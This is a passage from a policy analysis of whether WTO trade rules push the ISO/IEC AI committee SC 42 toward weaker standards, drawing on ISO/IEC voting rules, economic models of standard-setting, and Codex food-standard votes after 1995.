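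These clauses put American standards on the same level as international ones, however the American standards were developed. An AI diagnostic device with American approval could enter such a country without passing a local test, even if SC 42 had written a stricter standard that the country wanted to apply. For AI products that no American rule covers, it is unclear what the "applicable" standard would be, and a company might point to a voluntary American framework. The clauses cover goods, so a chatbot would again fall outside them. The United States has asked for broader promises on services. In November 2025, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services would not put unnecessary barriers in the way of American companies.

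The deals rely on the threat of tariffs and have no independent panel to rule on disputes. That threat weakened in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court held that the emergency powers law behind the original tariffs did not authorise them. Other American trade laws still allow tariffs after an investigation.

Their effect on the hypothesis is mixed. If meeting an American standard is enough in a partner country, a developer has less reason to try to soften an SC 42 draft. The pressure instead falls directly on the partner country's law, which may end up weaker even if the international text doesn't change.

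### What a regulator risks now

A country that sets strict rules for chatbots faces almost no legal pressure from international standards. GATS doesn't oblige it to use them, and the government most likely to object, the United States, would struggle to get a binding ruling. A country that sets strict rules for AI in medical devices or cars faces more pressure, because Article 2.4 applies to it in full, other members can question its rules in the TBT Committee several times a year, and a fellow member of the interim arrangement can bring a case that ends in a binding decision. Even if the country lost, WTO remedies don't cover past harm, and it would normally have months to change its law before facing retaliation.

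A small country that depends on exports to the United States could face a tariff threat sooner than any panel report, and the threat would not need a legal argument about standards.

WTO litigation therefore gives companies and governments little incentive at present to weaken SC 42's texts, and the least incentive for the most capable AI systems. But standards last longer than political deadlocks, as the Codex text on sardines did. A delegation to SC 42 that thinks ahead might bargain as though the Appellate Body will return and a later ruling will treat downloads as goods.

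## How ISO and IEC voting rules shape a text

A delegation that wants a softer SC 42 text needs enough votes to defeat a strict one, or enough standing to make the committee compromise. The hypothesis assumes that a small group can do this even when most countries disagree. That depends on the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, the procedural rulebook of both organisations. The current edition, from ISO/IEC (2026), replaced the separate supplement that SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, used to have.

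This rulebook's statement of purpose begins with the "special status" that the TBT Agreement gives international standards, and presents the procedures as a way to safeguard the six principles. When ISO (2026) explained the new edition to its committees, it listed meeting WTO requirements on consensus as a feature of one new procedure. Trade law's preference for international standards therefore influences how ISO and IEC run their committees, though this evidence doesn't show whether it affects the wording of standards.

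### From proposal to publication

Each country has one vote. National bodies can join a committee as P-members (participating members), which must vote and contribute, or as observers, which may comment and attend. A draft normally passes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote for 12 weeks (sometimes 8) on whether to start | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and in a large committee at least five must promise experts |
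| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | The group's experts, by consensus |
| Committee | National bodies comment, usually for 8 weeks | The chair, who judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote for 12 weeks and comment | All national bodies |
| Approval | National bodies vote for 6 weeks on a final draft | All national bodies |

The imagined standard on how well AI systems resist attacks would limit failures to 1 per cent. A country that opposes the project can vote against the proposal, but its vote counts only if it gives a reason. If the proposal passes, the limit goes to a working group. P-members appoint the group's experts, who act in a personal capacity and not as national representatives. An engineer from a company whose system fails 5 per cent of the time may sit in the group. Because the group works by consensus, the experts could loosen the limit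 before any country votes on it.

At the committee stage, the committee must respond to every comment. If two P-members object to the leadership's plan for revising the draft or sending it forward, the committee must discuss the plan at a meeting, so two countries can delay a text but not block it. The chair may now skip this stage if the working group's experts already agree, a decision the committee used to make.

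Changes are harder to make after the enquiry vote. The working group can still revise the text, but national bodies then vote yes or no on the final draft, and their technical comments on it are held until the next revision. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes skips the final vote.

ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months for a full standard.

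### Consensus is not a veto

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Under a note to the definition, consensus need not mean unanimity.

The definition leaves the committee's leaders a lot of discretion. Opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of the interests concerned has voiced it in minuted meetings and maintained it, and the leaders decide case by case which interests are important. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if they fail, they can record the objection and continue. The Directives state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If the leaders are unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds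 vote of the P-members may settle it.

An objector can appeal, for example by arguing that a decision harms trade, safety or health. But appeals about drafts must raise a question of principle or concern a text that could damage ISO's or IEC's reputation. Work on the draft continues through the approval stage during an appeal.

One company or country cannot formally block an SC 42 standard, but a chair has good reasons to give way to its objections. Losing a ballot delays a standard by months, and the committee must make every attempt to resolve negative votes even when a draft has enough support to pass. A country with a large AI industry is also easier to regard as an "important" interest than a country with a small one, although their votes count equally.

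### The thresholds

At both the enquiry and approval stages, a draft must meet two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

ISO and IEC don't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. A government therefore can't defeat the 1 per cent limit just by saying it would hurt a national company. It needs a technical objection, which is rarely hard to find in a field where experts disagree about measurement.

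If only P-members vote, the quarter rule decides the result, because a draft with three-quarters in favour also passes the two-thirds test. The two-thirds rule matters when many other national bodies vote. Suppose 36 P-members and 24 other national bodies vote, and all 24 are in favour. The quarter rule would allow 15 votes against, but the draft fails if more than 12 P-members oppose it.

Abstentions make it easier to block a draft. ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expertise or domestic agreement. If only 20 of SC 42's 49 P-members vote for or against a draft, and nobody else does, six negative votes defeat it.

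### An example with 36 countries

Suppose 36 P-members vote on a safety standard whose strictness runs from 0 to 10. Each has a limit, the strictest text it will accept, and votes for anything up to that limit. The numbers here are invented:

| Strictness of the text | Countries with this limit | Votes against the text | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 11% |
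| **4** | 5 | 8 | **22%** |
| 5 | 6 | 13 | 36% |
| 6 | 6 | 19 | 53% |
| 7 or more | 11 | 25 or more | 69% or more |

A quarter of the 36 votes is 9, so the strictest text that can pass has a strictness of 4, with eight votes against. If any one country could block the standard, the limit would be 1, and under a simple majority it would be 5.

In general, the ISO/IEC threshold produces a text at about the lower quartile of the countries' limits, which with 36 voters is the tenth-lowest limit. This text is less strict than the typical country would accept but stricter than the most reluctant country would. The most reluctant country has no special influence. If its limit fell from 1 to 0, the result would fall under a veto but stay at 4 under the quarter rule.

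Blocking is still easier than passing. Opponents need to win over only two of the five countries whose limit is exactly 4 to defeat the text at 4. Supporters would have to win over four of the 13 countries against a text at 5 to pass it. These numbers depend on the invented distribution, but with a three-quarters threshold, supporters always need more votes than opponents do.

The consensus stage could lower the result below 4. If the chair treats the eight opponents as an important interest and keeps revising the text until only one still objects, the result falls to 2. The vote limits how strict the text can be, and how long the chair keeps revising helps determine how far below that limit it ends up.

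The example also assumes that no country votes against a text for being too weak. Strict countries may do so if they prefer no standard to one that trading partners could cite against their laws. Suppose the 11 countries with limits of 7 or more reject anything below 5. The text at 4 then has 19 votes against it, and every weaker text has at least 11. No text passes. The voting rule that lets reluctant countries keep a standard weak also lets strict countries block a weak one, so the likely result is deadlock.

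### What higher legal stakes change

Suppose the tenth-lowest country values having an agreed standard at 12 units and loses 3 units for each step of strictness. It will accept a text with up to 4 steps of strictness.

If governments become likely to copy the standard into law, partly because of the legal premium, companies can no longer ignore strict clauses. The country then loses 4 units with each step, and its limit drops to 3. If the other countries near the threshold react the same way, the strictest text that can pass also becomes less strict, as the hypothesis predicts.

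But a standard that governments copy is also worth more to the country, because it opens more markets and gives the country's own law some protection at the WTO. If the standard's value rises from 12 to 16, the limit returns to 4. If it rises to 20, the limit becomes 5, and the country accepts a stricter text than it did before the stakes rose.

The hypothesis therefore holds only if the burden of strictness grows faster than the value of agreement. That is plausible for a country whose developers would fail the test, but much less plausible for one that mostly buys AI from abroad. The modest TBT presumption adds little to the value of agreement, but access to more markets could add much more.

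### What economists have found

Economists have modelled consensus committees, mostly those that choose between rival technologies. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat the process as a war of attrition. Two sponsors each have a proposal and know only its own quality. Neither can compromise or pay the other, so the committee waits until one gives in. The winner receives *W* times the quality of the adopted proposal and the loser receives *L* times. The authors define vested interest as

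*v* = (*W* − *L*) / *L*

For a given quality of proposal, the time a sponsor holds out is proportional to *v*. If *L* is 4 and *W* rises from 6 to 8, *v* doubles from 0.5 to 1 and the sponsor holds out twice as long. The sponsor of the better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. In this model, conflict delays the committee's decision, but the committee still picks the better proposal.

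A neutral participant can help by letting the contest run for a while and then choosing at random. This can work better than either an endless contest or an immediate coin toss, because early concessions weed out poor proposals. ISO chairs have no vote, but countries without a big AI industry could play a similar role, since a draft needs only a large majority. However, the model excludes compromise over wording, which under the hypothesis is the main way a text weakens.

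*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) models a committee that can compromise. Proposals improve over time, and the member with the best one offers concessions to win everyone's agreement. Some delay is useful because it produces a better technology. Delay becomes excessive when members care whose proposal wins and would lose much by making concessions. If higher stakes also make a standard more valuable to the group, the group loses more by waiting, which works against members' urge to hold out.

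In Simcoe's model, members who hold out longer adopt only better proposals, so the model does not predict worse standards either. But Simcoe warns that this effect could be quite weak if concessions damage the design, as when a committee tries to satisfy conflicting demands. A safety clause rewritten until nobody objects would be an example.

Simcoe then tested the model on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The stakes in these standards rose as the internet became commercial. The data cover 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of commercial email domains on each group's mailing list.

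Commercial groups might take longer than academic ones because they handle harder problems, so simply comparing the two could mislead. Simcoe therefore used a second kind of IETF document as a control. These documents go through the same publication process, often in the same group, but carry no official endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial interest slows standards more than it slows these documents, the extra delay probably comes from conflict.

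Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to developing a standard. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight extra months. Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for the unendorsed documents. Simcoe (2012), the version in the *American Economic Review*, also links the slowdown to conflict over who would gain.

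This is good evidence that higher stakes lead to harder bargaining, the first step of the hypothesis. The main risk to the finding is that groups moved contested drafts off the standards track, which Simcoe corrected for using the wording of first drafts. But the study measured how long drafts took, not how strict they were. The stakes also came from commerce rather than trade law, and the IETF works by "rough consensus" among individuals, without national votes.

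ISO's 36-month deadline may change how disagreement affects a text. Farrell and Simcoe note that in 1991 the IEC reported an average development time of 87 months. Members who disagreed could keep arguing. Under the deadline, a conflict that adds eight months uses up more than a fifth of the time, and a committee running out of time has to compromise, publish something else or give up. Disagreements that once delayed a standard could therefore now weaken its text, though nobody has yet had time to measure this.

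### Ways out of a deadlock

Committees can keep the clause but divide it into **options**. Under the Directives, an international standard may include options for differences between markets, including differences in legislation, if the committee justifies them and treats them as equally valid. They should be few and cover only a minority of the requirements. If SC 42 offered 1 per cent and 5 per cent as equal options, a country that required 1 per cent could say it had followed the standard. Options can therefore protect strict laws even though they make the standard less demanding. This guidance is based on the TBT Committee's principle that standards should not favour particular countries, so trade law influences the wording fairly directly.

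Drafters can also move a disputed limit into a **note**, where the number stays on the page but nobody has to meet it.

A committee can instead publish a different type of document. The approval rules vary, and so does the strictest text that could pass in the example of 36 countries:

| Document | Votes needed | Can it contain requirements? | Strictest text in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | Yes | 4 |
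| Technical Specification | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Yes | 4 (a text at 5 fails by one vote) |
| Publicly Available Specification | Simple majority of P-members voting | Yes | 5 |
| Technical Report | Simple majority of P-members voting | No | None |

A Technical Specification is the usual fallback when a draft standard fails. Committees can publish competing specifications with different technical solutions, provided that none conflicts with an existing International Standard, so a strict group and a lenient group could each get their own. The TBT Agreement's definition of a standard does not depend on the title ISO gives a document, so a panel might treat either specification as an international standard. A government could then choose between them.

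A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need and lasts six years at most. It can be stricter than a full standard because fewer countries need to agree. However, according to ISO, the 2026 Directives no longer allow a draft that has failed its ballot to be turned into a Publicly Available Specification.

A **Technical Report** cannot contain recommendations or permissions either, so a developer's home government could not cite one under Article 2.4 as permitting what a stricter law forbids.

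SC 42's recent specifications and reports could equally be the result of deadlock or of a young science, and the type of document alone is not enough to tell which.

A committee can postpone a decision by studying the subject as a preliminary work item for up to 24 months before proposing a project, or by leaving a disputed clause out and returning to it in the next edition. Under rules that apply from May 2027, a first edition can go up to five years before its review, though a committee may revise it sooner. In AI, a disputed number can become irrelevant in that time.

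Committees can also avoid much of the bargaining by voting on a text that someone else has written. The new adoption process, which replaces ISO's fast-track procedure, lets an approved outside organisation submit a finished document. If two-thirds of the P-members voting agree to consider it, the document can go to the enquiry ballot, where the usual thresholds apply. If it passes but needs immediate changes, the adoption ends unless the submitter has agreed to send it through the normal stages. In the example, an organisation could submit a text at 4 and win without going through a working group or committee stage, where the eight opponents could bargain it down.

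## What happened to food standards after 1995

Codex had been publishing voluntary food standards for three decades when two WTO agreements gave them legal weight on 1 January 1995. Its voting rules did not change that day, so a change in how governments behaved there soon afterwards may be an effect of the agreements.

Codex standards got most of their legal weight from the food safety agreement, which names Codex as the source of international standards on additives, contaminants, hygiene, and residues of pesticides and veterinary drugs, and requires governments to base their measures on those standards. The TBT Agreement covers much of the rest, such as labelling and product names, and a Codex standard on tinned sardines was decisive in a dispute under that agreement.

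### How Codex decides

A limit on drug residues in meat starts with the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, independent experts convened by FAO and WHO, the UN's food and health agencies. The experts assess the risk and recommend a maximum level. Government delegations discuss it in a specialist committee, and the Commission, where every member government has a seat, makes the final decision. The procedure has eight steps. The Commission adopts a draft provisionally at Step 5 and the final text at Step 8, where it can also hold a text without adopting or dropping it.

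In practice Codex decides by consensus, but as Maidana-Eletti explains, its rules allow majority voting, with one vote for each member. If the Commission votes on a standard, it needs a simple majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Industry associations and consumer groups can attend and speak but not vote.

Before 1995 governments seldom needed to fight over Codex standards, because a standard applied to a country only if its government formally accepted it. *Changing the Codex* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2002) quotes a representative of the Codex secretariat who told a WTO committee in November 1995 that the Commission was no longer a "gentlemen's club". Veggeland and Borgen think the label had been accurate, because a government would let a standard pass even if it disliked the standard and had no intention of following it. Under the food safety agreement, a standard counts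 at the WTO once the Commission has adopted it, whether or not governments have accepted it. Codex abolished the acceptance procedure in 2005, according to Suppan of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, an American think tank.

### The votes on growth promoters

The first big test came in July 1995, over cattle growth hormones, which the United States allowed and the European Community had banned since 1988. The Codex Alimentarius Commission voted 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions, to adopt standards for five of the six hormones later disputed at the WTO. According to Veggeland and Borgen, the European Community was in the minority. Three months later, the British government told Parliament that the limits in these standards were not binding and that the European ban remained (Hansard 1995). The United States challenged the ban at the WTO and won, in *EC – Hormones*.

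The dispute over the hormones began before the WTO existed, and Codex had already voted in 1991 not to adopt the standards. By 1995, losing such a vote had more serious consequences.

Limits for rBST, a genetically engineered hormone that raises cows' milk yield, reached Step 8 in 1995 and were still on hold there in 2012. The Commission can decide by a majority of one vote, but it put the limits aside because the vote would have been too close, according to Third World Network, a development campaign group.

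In 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission decided by a tiny margin on limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle put on more muscle and less fat. The experts had found the proposed limits safe, but the Commission had held them at Step 8 since 2010. A group of countries appointed to find a compromise had failed. The report of the Commission's 2011 session records the EU's complaint that the group's work had not always been transparent or neutral (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2011).

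According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), Ghana then asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Members agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41, agreed to vote on adoption by 68 to 64, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. FAO (2012) adds that seven abstained, and gives the limits as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney.

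China, India and Russia joined the EU in opposing the ractopamine limits, according to the Council of the EU's *Ractopamine* (2012). The American delegation thought the opposition rested mainly on consumer concerns rather than science, while the EU argued that the safety data were insufficient. The EU said in its *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) that standards had to be universally accepted to apply universally. The United States was pleased with the result of the vote, but said that voting should be a rare exception.

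The next drug, a growth promoter called zilpaterol, took eleven years. In 2012 the EU opposed even asking the experts to evaluate it, arguing that the work would be wasted because the EU would later block consensus. The Codex Commission sent it to the experts anyway. In November 2022 members voted to advance the limits to Step 5 but refused, in a second vote, to skip ahead to Step 8 (Codex Alimentarius Commission 2022).

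USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) covers the final round. The United Kingdom proposed a footnote that might let members abstain from accepting the limits. Canada, Brazil and the United States were among those opposed, and the United States argued that the footnote would devalue an adopted standard. The EU proposed holding the text at Step 8 again. Neither proposal won consensus, and the Commission voted 86 to 51 to advance the limits and 88 to 49 to adopt them.

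These fights were unusual. The same 2023 session adopted 426 pesticide limits and more than 400 provisions on food additives by consensus, though some members recorded reservations. Countries already have opposing laws on growth promoters, which is not the case for most matters that food standards cover.

### Bigger delegations

Veggeland and Borgen wanted to know how far the WTO had changed Codex more generally. They read meeting reports, interviewed officials from governments and international organisations, and sat in the Norwegian delegation at an April 2001 meeting of the Committee on General Principles, which sets rules for all of Codex's work. They also counted who had attended that committee before and after 1995:

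| Year | Countries | Delegates | Average delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 23 | 62 | 2.7 |
| 1992 | 19 | 58 | 3.1 |
| 2000 | 54 | 193 | 3.6 |
| 2001 | 57 | 193 | 3.4 |

Most of the growth in attendance at Codex meetings came from more countries taking part, and delegations grew only slightly. The exception was the Cairns Group, an alliance of farm exporters such as Australia, Argentina and Brazil that campaigns for freer agricultural trade. Its members' average delegation grew from 1.5 people in 1989 to 3.3 in 2001, and they had begun to agree on positions before meetings.

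The evidence on delegates' backgrounds is weaker than Veggeland and Borgen suggest. By their own counts, 32 of 193 delegates in 2000 and 41 of 193 in 2001 (17 and 21 per cent) came from diplomatic services and from ministries of trade, finance and foreign affairs, though they write that most did. They count ten such delegates in 1989 and 1992, and if that means ten at each meeting, the share was already about 16 or 17 per cent. The number from foreign ministries rose more sharply, from none in 1989 and one in 1992 to 14 in 2001.

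A much larger count also shows growth. Klotz (2018), in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*, compiled it by hand from the participant lists in 871 committee reports. Between the years up to 1995 and the years from then to 2015, the average number of countries taking part each year rose from 74 to 144, and the number of government delegates from 974 to 2,449. Non-governmental organisations, most of them in effect industry associations, rose from 37 to 76, and their delegates from 103 to 366. Their delegations grew proportionally faster than those of governments, from about three people each to about five.

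These averages exaggerate the break in 1995, because the earlier period includes the 1960s, when Codex was new and small. Klotz's charts show attendance at several committees rising from the start of the Uruguay Round, the 1986–1993 negotiations that created the WTO. Governments may have been anticipating the new rules, or attendance may have been rising for some other reason.

Klotz also expected large exporters to become more central in Codex after 1995, but the data do not clearly support this. The United States was the most active country and sent more people after 1995, but by one measure the network as a whole stayed about as centred on a few participants as before. Industry already had a strong presence in some committees. In the committee on pesticide residues, one association of agrochemical manufacturers sent ten delegates on average, more than any country.

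### Trade law in technical meetings

Attendance is evidence of interest, but the hypothesis is about bargaining. Veggeland and Borgen's best evidence about bargaining comes from the 2001 meeting, where delegations were drafting principles for risk analysis, the method Codex uses to turn scientific findings into food rules. The delegations disagreed on three points.

The United States and the Cairns Group wanted the principles to guide only Codex itself, while the EU wanted them to guide national governments too. Everyone accepted that the food safety agreement lets a government take temporary measures when the evidence is incomplete, but Argentina wanted to delete any reference to a "precautionary principle", and Bolivia feared that countries would use it to justify protectionism. The EU wanted to keep the reference. The two camps also disagreed over how far Codex should consider matters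 other than health science, such as animal welfare. The committee settled none of the three points that year, and it had already failed to agree on precaution in 2000.

Veggeland and Borgen note that these were the same camps as in the WTO's farm trade talks, and conclude that governments judged each phrase by how it might be used in a WTO dispute. The WHO's representative seemed to share the worry, and reminded the meeting that risk analysis was "a health issue with trade implications". Veggeland and Borgen developed the argument in a 2005 journal article, *Negotiating international food standards*.

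The three points were chosen because they were controversial, so the meeting is not evidence of how often trade law comes up in ordinary committee work. But trade law also came up in the late 1990s, when the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered guidelines on the inspection and certification of traded food. Some delegations asked for a different title to avoid unexpected WTO consequences. The WTO's representative replied that the title would probably make no difference, according to the Commission's report of the session. The Commission adopted the guidelines by 46 votes to 16. The United States, supported by Chile, India, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, objected that governments had not had time to consider the guidelines' legal effect under the WTO agreements.

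After the ractopamine vote, the EU's governments used draft conclusions of the Council of the EU to express concern about the narrow majority and to recall that the WTO agreements had given Codex standards legal relevance.

Other scholars describe the same shift. According to Klotz, a 2007 legal study by Masson-Matthee reviewed earlier research and found that after 1995 consensus was harder to reach and members were keener to protect rules they already had. Büthe and Mattli (2011), whom Klotz also cites, looked at how developing countries and private groups took part. Klotz reports that Büthe's *Institutionalization and its consequences* (2015) concludes that the WTO link gave countries more to lose by ignoring Codex and made Codex rule-making much more contentious. According to Maidana-Eletti, Livermore (2006) observed that for its first thirty years Codex mattered mostly to developing countries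 that wanted access to rich markets, and that rich countries paid it far more attention after 1995. That fits the legal explanation, since rich countries with their own food laws were the ones that had been free to ignore Codex.

### Weaker, stricter or only more disputed

None of these studies measured how strict the standards were. Klotz counted the texts Codex adopted and found that the pace jumped in 1981 and then stayed about the same. Revisions became more frequent during the Uruguay Round, and amendments did so in the early 2000s. So the legal change did not slow Codex down overall, although rBST, zilpaterol and the risk principles were all long delayed.

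The contested drug limits are exact numbers based on the experts' advice, and they do not look like a lowest common denominator. In 2012, nearly half of the countries voting opposed them. The limits were lenient from the EU's point of view because they allowed residues of drugs that the EU prohibits, but this leniency did not come from a search for wording that everyone could accept. The supporters used their majority to adopt the limits, and in 2023 they rejected a footnote that would have softened the text.

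The principles on risk analysis fit the hypothesis better. Codex adopted a version for its own use in 2003 and a separate text for governments in 2007. The 2003 version calls precaution "an inherent element of risk analysis" but not a principle, wording that both the EU and the exporting countries could accept. The EU, which wanted more room for strict food laws, had asked for flexible wording all along, while the exporters wanted tight definitions. The vague wording is therefore not clear evidence that legal stakes weakened the text. Countries with strict AI laws would also have reason to accept vague standards, since these would leave more room for their laws.

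Codex adopted no standard for rBST, which suited the countries that banned it. Overall, Codex standards became more disputed after 1995. The disputes sometimes led to delay or vague wording, and sometimes to an exact text that many members rejected.

A better test would compare the veterinary drug limits that the experts recommended with those that Codex adopted, before and after 1995. If legal stakes weaken standards, the gap should have widened.

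### What else changed in the 1990s

None of these studies compares Codex with other bodies that write food standards but are not named in the food safety agreement, such as the OECD and the UN Economic Commission for Europe, so it is hard to separate the law's effect from the effects of other events. In 1996 the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in people, and genetically modified crops reached the market at about the same time. Either could have brought more officials to meetings on food safety. From 2004 an FAO and WHO fund paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend Codex meetings, which must explain some of the later growth in Klotz's figures, but not the growth that Veggeland and Borgen found by 2001.

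The attendance comparison also rests on four meetings of one committee, with an eight-year gap in the middle. The timing of the rBST and hormone votes and governments' own statements mentioning the WTO are more persuasive than the attendance figures.

The food safety agreement also names Codex, so nobody has to prove that it is an international body. A government that wants more protection than a Codex standard provides must generally justify this with a risk assessment, whereas under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement the burden of proof is on the complainant. Departing from a Codex safety standard is therefore riskier than departing from an SC 42 standard, so any effect on SC 42 should be smaller. However, attendance also grew sharply in the Codex committee on food labelling, whose work falls largely under the TBT Agreement. The weaker duty may be enough to attract governments, or attendance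 may have grown for reasons unrelated to either agreement.

### The same votes under ISO and IEC rules

ISO and IEC reject a draft standard if more than a quarter of the votes cast are against it. None of the four Codex texts with a recorded count would have passed:

| Text | For | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 47% |
| Inspection guidelines, late 1990s | 46 | 16 | 26% |
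| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 49% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 36% |

The guidelines would have failed by one vote. ISO and IEC also ignore votes against a draft that are submitted without technical reasons, so some of the countries that opposed ractopamine because of consumer concerns would have needed a scientific objection as well, which the EU already had.

A bare majority in SC 42 is therefore unlikely to give legal weight to a text that nearly half the members reject, as happened in Codex. Both strict and lax countries could block a text they reject, as in the earlier example.

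The pressure to compromise carries over to SC 42 and should be stronger there. To pass the zilpaterol limits under ISO and IEC rules, supporters would have had to win over 15 of the 49 opponents, and accepting the British footnote was probably the easiest way to do it. At Codex they could pass the limits without it. In SC 42, a majority of that size would have to accept a similar compromise, such as an option or a clause deferring to national law, or give up the standard.

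It is less clear that governments would organise themselves in SC 42 as they did at Codex. The WTO camps reappeared at Codex because its members are governments, and the ministries that instructed the trade negotiators could also instruct its delegates. But many ISO and IEC national bodies are private organisations, and the experts who write the first drafts take part in a personal capacity. A trade ministry that wanted to change an AI standard would first have to persuade its own national body.

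SC 42 also could not leave a disputed text on hold for 17 years, because ISO and IEC cancel projects that miss their deadlines. Both sides would know that opponents of a clause needed to hold out for only three or four years.

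## Who takes part in the AI committee and what they want

Unlike Codex delegates, SC 42's experts come mostly from software companies, consultancies, universities and public agencies. Whether they bargain with the WTO in mind depends on who they are and what they want from the work.

### Members, working groups and leaders

In December 2020, SC 42 had 31 participating countries, 16 observing countries and six published standards, according to an archived ISO page. By September 2025, it had 75 participating and observing countries in total. In July 2026, Luxembourg's standards agency counted 44 published standards and 48 in development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

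Many member countries do not attend meetings. The hosts of the committee's 17th plenary, in Singapore in April 2026, expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. That is about half the member countries and a third of the registered experts. Absent countries can still vote, but ISO and IEC encourage those without the expertise to abstain, so a few dozen countries probably decide most texts.

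Smaller groups do the drafting:

| Group | Subject | Example of recent work |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Reporting AI incidents |
| WG 2 | Data | Quality of generative AI's output data |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Human oversight, risks in generative AI |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Teams of humans and machines |
| WG 5 | Computing methods | Efficient model training |
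| JWG 2 (joint, with software engineers) | Testing | Red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system fail |
| JWG 4 (joint, with industrial control engineers) | Functional safety | AI in safety-critical functions |

Two more joint groups deal with health informatics and natural language processing.

Wael William Diab, whom ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Centres of expertise* lists as American, chairs SC 42 until the end of 2027. A convenor leads each working group. David Filip, a standards director at Huawei's research centre in Ireland, leads WG 3, and Adam Smith of the AIQI Consortium leads the testing group, according to the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing. An employee of a Chinese company therefore leads one of the groups that matter most for safety. The consensus rule and the later ballots stop Huawei from controlling the text, but a convenor sets the pace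 of a group's work and has a large say in when it has reached agreement.

### Who the experts work for

ISO and IEC do not publish who employs SC 42's experts, so there is no reliable count by sector for the whole committee. JTC 21, the European committee, has surveyed its participants about their interests and experience, but SC 42 appears to have done nothing similar.

India's national body, the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), did publish names. Its *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, from about August 2024, includes 38 people. Fifteen worked for private companies, seven of them for Tata Consultancy Services and others for Infosys, Intel, Samsung and ABB. Five came from universities and colleges, and four from Wadhwani AI, a non-profit. Most of the others worked for public agencies or an industry association, or took part in a personal capacity. Nobody on the list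 represented a trade union or a consumer group.

Many of these people did little. They held 78 registrations across the groups, and for 36 of those BIS noted that it had received no further response from the expert. When BIS kept someone on, it often cited one of India's own proposals as the reason. For example, an Intel engineer stayed in the testing group because he was editing an Indian project there, and others stayed to work on India's proposed guidance for generative AI applications.

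China has about twice as many registrations in SC 42. At a press conference in November 2026, its market regulator said that China had 155, covering every working group, and nearly 400 experts across ISO and IEC's AI work (王 and 曹 2026, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*). One expert can hold several registrations, so China probably has fewer than 155 people in SC 42. Luxembourg, with well under a million inhabitants, had 28 delegates following SC 42 and JTC 21 in July 2026.

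China, India and Luxembourg each have one vote in a ballot. Sending many people helps earlier, when the working groups write the drafts, because a country with people in every group can comment on every clause.

### What business wants

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) gives the fullest statement of business aims in its July 2025 policy paper, *AI governance and standards*. The ICC objects to national and regional technical requirements because they raise compliance costs and slow the adoption of AI. It wants regional standards to be compatible with ISO/IEC standards, and identical where possible. It also suggests that governments could treat conformance with a standard as enough to meet a legal requirement.

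The ICC's argument is about market access. It mentions the WTO only in a footnote, which cites the six principles as the source of good procedure in standards bodies. It does not mention the duty in Article 2.4 or the presumption in Article 2.5, although a lawyer for its members could have used both. No large American developer appears to have given the TBT Agreement as its reason for joining SC 42 either, though companies seldom explain in public why they send engineers to a committee.

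The ICC also complains that some participants use standards projects to pursue their "specific public policy or trade interests". It gives no examples, and businesses have trade interests too, but the complaint suggests that the kind of bargaining the hypothesis describes happens in AI standards work.

American companies can directly influence their country's position. INCITS, an information technology standards organisation, administers the advisory group that prepares American positions in SC 42's parent committee, according to ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025). INCITS shares an address with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies. The federal government can take part in such advisory groups but does not run them.

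Auditors and consultants have a reason to take part in SC 42 even without trade law, because every company that seeks a certificate is a possible customer. The testing and certification industry's association, the TIC Council, takes part directly in working groups, according to ISO. Diab told a European audience in 2024 that making audits and certification possible was increasingly important for SC 42, and the committee's programme reflects this. After the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the standard for its auditors, the committee started work on a framework for certification schemes, a model for assessing companies' development processes and "trustworthiness fact labels".

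### The American and Chinese governments

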